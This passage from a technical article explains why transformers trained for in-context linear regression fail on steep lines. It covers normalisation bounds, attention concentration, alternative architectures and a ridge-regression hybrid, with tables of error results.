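|ŷ| ≤ ‖u‖ (g√d + ‖β‖) + |c|.

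The right-hand side depends only on the weights, so the same bound holds for every prompt and query. Naim and Asher prove it for any continuous readout and for RMSNorm, a common variant of LayerNorm that divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. Every non-constant polynomial eventually exceeds any bound, so no such network can achieve distribution-independent learning of polynomials over the whole real line.

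The proof does not involve training data. Even a network with random weights has a limit, so finding one in a trained network is not evidence that the network stored its extreme training outputs.

The theorem does not fix the value of the limit, which depends on the length of the readout vector u. With d = 256, γ equal to 1 everywhere, and no shift or constant, the bound is 16‖u‖. A readout vector of length 2 allows predictions up to 32, and one of length 200 up to 3,200. Training must make the range wide enough for the outputs that occur often, but widening it much further would not meaningfully reduce the loss. The limit could therefore end up near the edge of the training outputs, as it did in the networks of 2024, without the network storing a maximum.

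The final normalisation also bends predictions before they reach the limit. Suppose z has mean zero, a component p in the direction of u, and length R in all other directions. With the same simple γ and no shift or constant, and ignoring ε, the prediction is

ŷ = L p / √(p² + R²), with L = 16‖u‖.

The prediction is 0.0995L when p is a tenth of R, 0.71L when p equals R, and only 0.995L when p is ten times R. A network could therefore compute the right answer and store it in p, then lose its magnitude in the final normalisation. If so, removing that normalisation and retraining should restore regression.

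### Where predictions settle for distant queries

In GPT-2-style networks, predictions become constant as the query moves away because of how each layer uses the residual stream. A bound on the predictions would not be enough to explain this. Each layer works on a normalised copy of the stream, so what it adds to the stream is bounded. The query x enters the stream as x times an embedding vector e, so the last vector is xe + r, where r stays within a fixed bound for any query and context.

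For a very large x, the term xe dominates, and normalisation keeps only its direction. The prediction approaches one value for large positive queries and another for large negative ones, regardless of the examples. A network of this design therefore cannot extend a line indefinitely.

In a 2026 lemma, Naim and Asher prove a related result for a single softmax attention layer without normalisation or positional encodings. As the query x grows in magnitude, the layer's output approaches xa + b±, where a depends on the weights and the length of the context but not on the numbers in it. Only the constants b₊ and b₋ (for positive and negative queries) depend on the examples. The workshop paper had argued by induction that the output of deeper attention-only networks also approaches a linear function.

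The opening prompt, (0, 1), (1, 3), (4, ?), illustrates the lemma. If a head scores each pair of numbers by their product, the query 4 scores 0, 4, 4 and 12 with the context numbers 0, 1, 1 and 3, and 16 with itself. After the softmax, 98% of the query's attention goes to itself. At a query of 10, its own score is 100 and the next highest is 30, so the examples have almost no influence. If the head reverses the sign of its scores, nearly all the attention goes to the smallest number in the context.

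The researchers also estimated where predictions settle for networks with small feed-forward networks in place of the linear embedding and readout. The last column gives the largest output that training could produce.

| Degree | Large positive queries | Large negative queries | Largest training output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.389 | 0.146 | 2 |
| 2 | −0.483 | 0.230 | 3 |
| 3 | −0.350 | 0.563 | 4 |
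| 4 | −1.134 | 2.035 | 5 |
| 5 | −2.385 | 1.681 | 6 |
| 6 | −0.460 | 0.482 | 7 |

None of these values exceeds about 41% of the largest training output, and the network with the widest training range has some of the smallest values. These results do not support the 2024 conjecture that the limits are memorised extremes.

These networks can also produce larger values than those in the table. The degree-1 network has a mean squared error of about 0.00001 on ordinary prompts, where many correct outputs are well above 0.389. The term "boundary value" therefore covers two quantities. One is the level that predictions approach when the query is far away, which the table gives. The other is the highest prediction for queries of ordinary size, such as the ceiling of 30 for 9x in 2024, where the queries stayed within the training range.

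For ordinary queries, the main evidence against the idea that networks store the most extreme outputs from training is still the network trained on normally distributed data. Its outputs had a ceiling of 13.7, even though its training data included larger ones. The ceiling of 30 could still be a stored maximum, but the theorem makes that explanation unnecessary.

The nonlinear embedding and readout made little difference to accuracy. At σ = 10 the degree-1 network's error was 30.9, compared with 27.1 for the standard network, so the linear embedding and readout do not cause the failure.

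### Distant queries in ten dimensions

Naim and Asher also looked for limits in a task with ten inputs and nonlinear functions, which they modelled on part of TabPFN's synthetic training data. Each prompt's hidden function was a random neural network with no bias terms and one layer of 100 ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The inputs were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and each prompt held up to 100 examples.

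The researchers tested 20 pairs of function and context, each with 40 examples. They kept the examples fixed and moved the query outwards along each of the ten axes. The functions had no bias terms, so doubling the query doubles the correct output. The predictions instead levelled off at finite values, which differed between axes and between the two directions along an axis. The argument about xe + r implies this, because each axis has its own embedding vector. Levelling off is therefore not limited to lines or to single inputs.

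### Retraining without the final normalisation

Naim and Asher retrained the network without its last layer. The bound above does not apply to this network, but it still fit steep lines poorly. Its error at σ = 10 was 36.0, compared with 27.1 for the standard network and 44.4 for always answering zero. This suggests that the last layer was not merely cutting off an otherwise correct line.

The final normalisation is therefore not the only obstacle to regression at large scales. But the retrained network may have learned a different rule, so its failure does not show what the standard network computes before its last step.

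The experiment also leaves another limit in place if, as its description suggests, the researchers removed only the final normalisation. The last vector is still xe + r with r bounded, and the prediction becomes

ŷ = (u·e) x + u·r + c.

This can grow without limit as the query grows, but its slope for large queries, u·e, is the same for every prompt. When x is between −1 and 1, as in the test, the prediction stays bounded however large the outputs in the context are. The normalisations inside the layers could therefore account for part of the remaining error.

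An experiment in Naim and Asher's workshop paper avoids this problem by removing layer normalisation altogether. The table compares its results with the lowest error possible for any predictor whose outputs stay within ±2, the range of the training outputs.

| Network | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With normalisation | 0.000035 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 4.0 | 27.9 |
| Without normalisation | 0.0000097 | 0.003 | 0.16 | 3.0 | 25.4 |
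| Lowest possible within ±2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 3.5 | 26.0 |

These errors come from a single set of 100 test functions, so small differences mean little. But at σ = 2 and σ = 3, the network without normalisation has a much lower error than any predictor confined to ±2 could reach, so it must accurately predict many outputs beyond its training range. This is evidence that normalisation restricts a rule that would otherwise extend somewhat further. At σ = 10 the advantage is nearly gone, so the rule itself fails at larger scales.

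Normalisation may also help with regression. The construction in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* uses it to divide, so a network without it would need another way to divide. Still, removing normalisation need not damage a transformer if the other weights can adapt. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 language models to work without layer normalisation. For the largest, GPT-2 XL, the loss on new text rose by only 0.03. Deleting the layers from a finished network would be a poor test, because its other weights have adapted to them.

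Ordinary networks trained to fit one function, without any context, show why removing normalisation can lift the limit on outputs without restoring regression. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, trained small ReLU networks on points from a sine wave, a line and a quadratic. Beyond the data, networks without normalisation typically continued the local trend, while the predictions of networks with a single normalisation layer, placed anywhere, soon levelled off. The paper also proves that for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, one such layer keeps the expected prediction bounded for every input.

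A network trained on a single line can extrapolate correctly by continuing the trend because its weights contain that line's slope. An in-context network uses the same weights for every line, so it has to get the slope from the prompt. Removing normalisation lets predictions grow, but does not ensure they grow at the rate the examples imply.

### Widening the output range

Enlarging γ, the scale of the final normalisation, also raises the limit. Naim and Asher multiplied γ in an already trained network, and trained new networks with γ either fixed at 2 or started at a large value. The table gives the networks' errors.

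| γ in the final normalisation | σ = 1 | σ = 3 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.000009 | 0.62 | 4.3 | 27.1 |
| Multiplied by 1.5 after training | 0.18 | 0.41 | 2.5 | 22.8 |
| Multiplied by 2 after training | 0.73 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 17.2 |
| Multiplied by 5 after training | 11.2 | 31.0 | 26.9 | 16.3 |
| Fixed at 2 during training | 0.000009 | 0.85 | 5.8 | 38.7 |
| Large at the start of training | 0.00003 | 0.93 | 6.5 | 37.8 |

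Multiplying γ by a factor k after training lowers the error on steep lines but raises it sharply on familiar ones. This is unavoidable with a linear readout, because the change multiplies every prediction's distance from a fixed value by k, including predictions that were already right. The error on familiar lines should therefore grow in proportion to (k − 1)², and the three errors at σ = 1 fit this almost exactly. The experiment shows that the standard network's predictions for steep lines are usually too small, but it cannot show whether the network would do regression if its output range were wider.

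The networks trained with a larger γ were accurate on familiar lines but even worse than the standard network at σ = 10. However, a larger γ does not guarantee a wider output range, because the bound depends on the product of γ and the readout weights. A network trained with γ fixed at 2 can keep the same limit by halving its readout weights. A stronger test would fix the readout weights too, or measure the network's output range after training.

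Longer training is unlikely to help either. When Naim and Asher measured the error on familiar lines every 20,000 steps, it fell at first and then fluctuated within a narrow range.

### Multiplying the outputs in the context

The label-scaling test multiplies every output in the context by α and leaves the inputs and query unchanged. The ratio r(α) compares the growth of the predictions with that of the outputs. It is 1 for any scale-equivariant rule, but if a network's predictions are bounded, it must eventually fall towards zero as α grows.

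A limit on outputs has little effect on the ratio when α is small. Suppose a predictor finds each line exactly but cuts off its answers at ±2. For lines with coefficients and inputs between −1 and 1, its ratio would be 0.95 at α = 2 and 0.32 at α = 10. A ratio below 0.95 at α = 2 would suggest that something besides the cut-off was also shrinking the predictions.

For lines, the coefficient-scale shift is almost the same test. A scale-equivariant rule would have the same NMSE at every σ, but Naim and Asher report 0.00002 at σ = 1, 0.02 at σ = 2, 0.15 at σ = 3 and 0.65 at σ = 10. The network is clearly not equivariant, even at σ = 2, where most correct outputs are still no larger than 2.

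In the ten-dimensional task, the NMSE was 0.23 on ordinary prompts and rose gradually to 0.79 as the researchers multiplied the outputs by up to 10. Widening the range of the inputs raised it faster, to 0.77 at a factor of 3. The functions have no bias terms, so tripling an input also triples its output. The second test therefore changes both, which may be one reason its errors grow sooner. Garg and colleagues' network was also much more sensitive to the scale of its inputs than to the scale of its coefficients.

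*How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) gives a condition for scale equivariance in a stack of attention layers with no normalisation, residual connections or bias terms. If multiplying all the stack's vectors by a positive number leaves the attention weights unchanged, the output is multiplied by the same number. Standard regression networks fail to meet these requirements because their attention weights can change with the size of the outputs, their bias terms do not grow with the data, and normalisation removes information about size.

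Scale equivariance is also easy to impose from outside the network. Naim and Asher divided the outputs in each prompt by a measure of their size, ran the network, and multiplied its prediction by the same measure. This improved accuracy on very steep lines, so the unfamiliar size of the outputs causes part of the failure. But it reduced accuracy in and near the training range, raising the error at σ = 1 from 0.000009 to 0.10.

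That is nearly a quarter of the error from always answering zero, and an exactly equivariant rule would keep this proportion at every scale. Rescaling therefore replaces an excellent rule for familiar lines with a mediocre rule for all lines. One possible reason is that dividing by the size of the outputs can create unfamiliar functions. For instance, if the network divides by the standard deviation, 0.2x becomes roughly 1.7x, steeper than any line in the original training data.

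### Attention narrows to a few positions

Naim and Asher found that attention becomes more concentrated as σ grows. They measure this by the effective context size, which is roughly the number of positions that attention is spread over. Equal attention to 20 positions gives a size of 20, and attention to a single position gives 1. At σ = 9 the effective size was about 1.8, although a full prompt contains 40 examples.

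Softmax attention concentrates on the highest-scoring examples as the differences between scores grow. Scores of 1 and 0 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, but scores of 10 and 0 give 0.99995 and 0.00005. If larger outputs in the context produce larger differences in score, a head that averaged many examples in training may put nearly all its weight on one or two when the line is steep.

Concentrated attention is not necessarily a fault, because two noiseless examples determine a line and the network's 96 heads can each attend to different positions. A low effective context size could cause the errors or just be another effect of unfamiliar prompts.

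To separate these possibilities, the researchers flattened the attention of a trained network by dividing every score by a temperature T before the softmax. With T = 2, the error was 0.0002 at σ = 1 and 30.0 at σ = 10. With T = 20, the errors were 0.15 and 37.3. With T = 1,000,000, which gives every position practically equal attention, they were 0.27 and 40.8. Mild flattening sometimes reduced the error slightly at intermediate scales, but strong flattening increased it at every scale.

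They also trained a network with flattened attention from the start. It did well on familiar lines, but its error at σ = 10 was 30.4. This test has a weakness similar to that of the experiments with γ, because a network can learn longer query and key vectors, which enlarge the scores and cancel the temperature. The result therefore shows that training with a temperature does not help, but it does not show that the network's attention stayed flat.

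Other kinds of attention did no better. The researchers trained networks from scratch with linear attention, and with sparsemax and entmax, which can set small weights to exactly zero. They did the same with CosFormer, which replaces the softmax and gives more weight to nearby positions.

| Attention | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 4.3 | 27.1 |
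| Linear | 0.000009 | 0.03 | 3.5 | 29.7 |
| 1.5-entmax | 0.000004 | 0.07 | 4.3 | 28.1 |
| Sparsemax | 0.0001 | 0.06 | 4.6 | 32.9 |
| CosFormer | 0.000007 | 0.05 | 5.6 | 37.5 |

So the failure can occur without the concentrating effect of softmax. But these networks apparently kept the rest of the standard architecture, including the final normalisation, which limits their outputs regardless of the attention rule. If their limits were near 2, even a perfect regression algorithm would have had an error of about 26 at σ = 10, which is not far below the errors of the softmax, linear and entmax networks.

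The result for linear attention therefore does not contradict the earlier proofs. Zhang and colleagues' model is a single layer of linear attention with no normalisation or feed-forward network, and it handles coefficients of any size once the prompts are long enough. Measuring how much of the failure comes from attention would require changing the attention rule in networks without normalisation.

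### A network without attention or normalisation

Naim and Asher also trained a network that is not a transformer. It passes each example (x, y) through a small network φ, averages the results over the context, and gives the average and the query to a second network ρ, which makes the prediction:

ŷ = ρ(x′, (1/n) Σᵢ φ(xᵢ, yᵢ)).

Both φ and ρ have four layers of width 256. The model has no attention, position code or normalisation, and the order of the examples cannot affect its output.

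In principle, this design suits least squares for lines. If φ outputs x, y, x² and xy, their averages contain everything needed to compute the slope and intercept, and ρ only has to combine them. The trained network learned familiar lines well, with an error of 0.00007. But its error rose to 0.26 at σ = 2, 7.8 at σ = 5 and 41.9 at σ = 10, close to the 44.4 it would get by always answering zero.

The failure under coefficient scaling is therefore not specific to transformers, and the transformer did considerably better than the averaging network. At σ = 2, a predictor that keeps both coefficients within the training range has an error of at least 0.22. The transformer's error was far below that, so it does extend its rule beyond the training coefficients. The averaging network's error was not far below 0.22, so there is no sign that it does the same.

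A likely cause in both networks is that they must learn arithmetic from examples. To use the formula for the slope, φ has to multiply x by y, and ρ has to divide. A network that learns these operations only for numbers up to 2 may not perform them correctly on larger ones. The same problem affects the approximate multiplication in Akyürek and colleagues' constructions. Liu and colleagues found that transformers struggle to multiply precisely even on numbers like those in training.

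One alternative network is not enough to show that learned networks in general fail this way. Lutz and colleagues' networks with random rotations learned a rule that preserves coefficients of any size, but they had far more of regression's symmetry built in. The results so far suggest that flexible networks do not learn scale equivariance just from training on a narrow range of functions, and that the architecture has to supply much of it.

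### Building the regression step in

The last of the 2026 experiments uses a hybrid network. A transformer receives only the inputs and turns each one into 16 numbers, called features. The network adds a constant feature and then fits the context outputs to these features by ridge regression, using the exact formula with λ = 0.001. The outputs never pass through the transformer, so multiplying them by α multiplies the prediction by exactly α.

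| Network | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 4.3 | 27.1 |
| Averaging network | 0.00007 | 0.26 | 7.8 | 41.9 |
| Transformer with ridge regression | 0.0007 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Always answering zero | 0.44 | 1.8 | 11.1 | 44.4 |

The hybrid's error is more than 300 times lower than the standard transformer's at σ = 10. Its NMSE is about 0.002 at both σ = 1 and σ = 10, as scale equivariance requires. On lines like those seen in training, however, its error is nearly 80 times higher than that of the standard transformer, which can adapt all its weights to that range.

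The researchers wrote the regression step into the hybrid's architecture. Its success shows that the test is easy for a network that uses a suitable rule, but is not evidence that a transformer can learn the rule. They acknowledge that in many real applications nobody knows the right fitting method in advance, and the model has to infer from the examples how to predict.

The built-in step also protects only against changes in the outputs. The transformer still has to learn the features from inputs between −1 and 1, and the ridge formula does not ensure that these features remain useful outside that interval.
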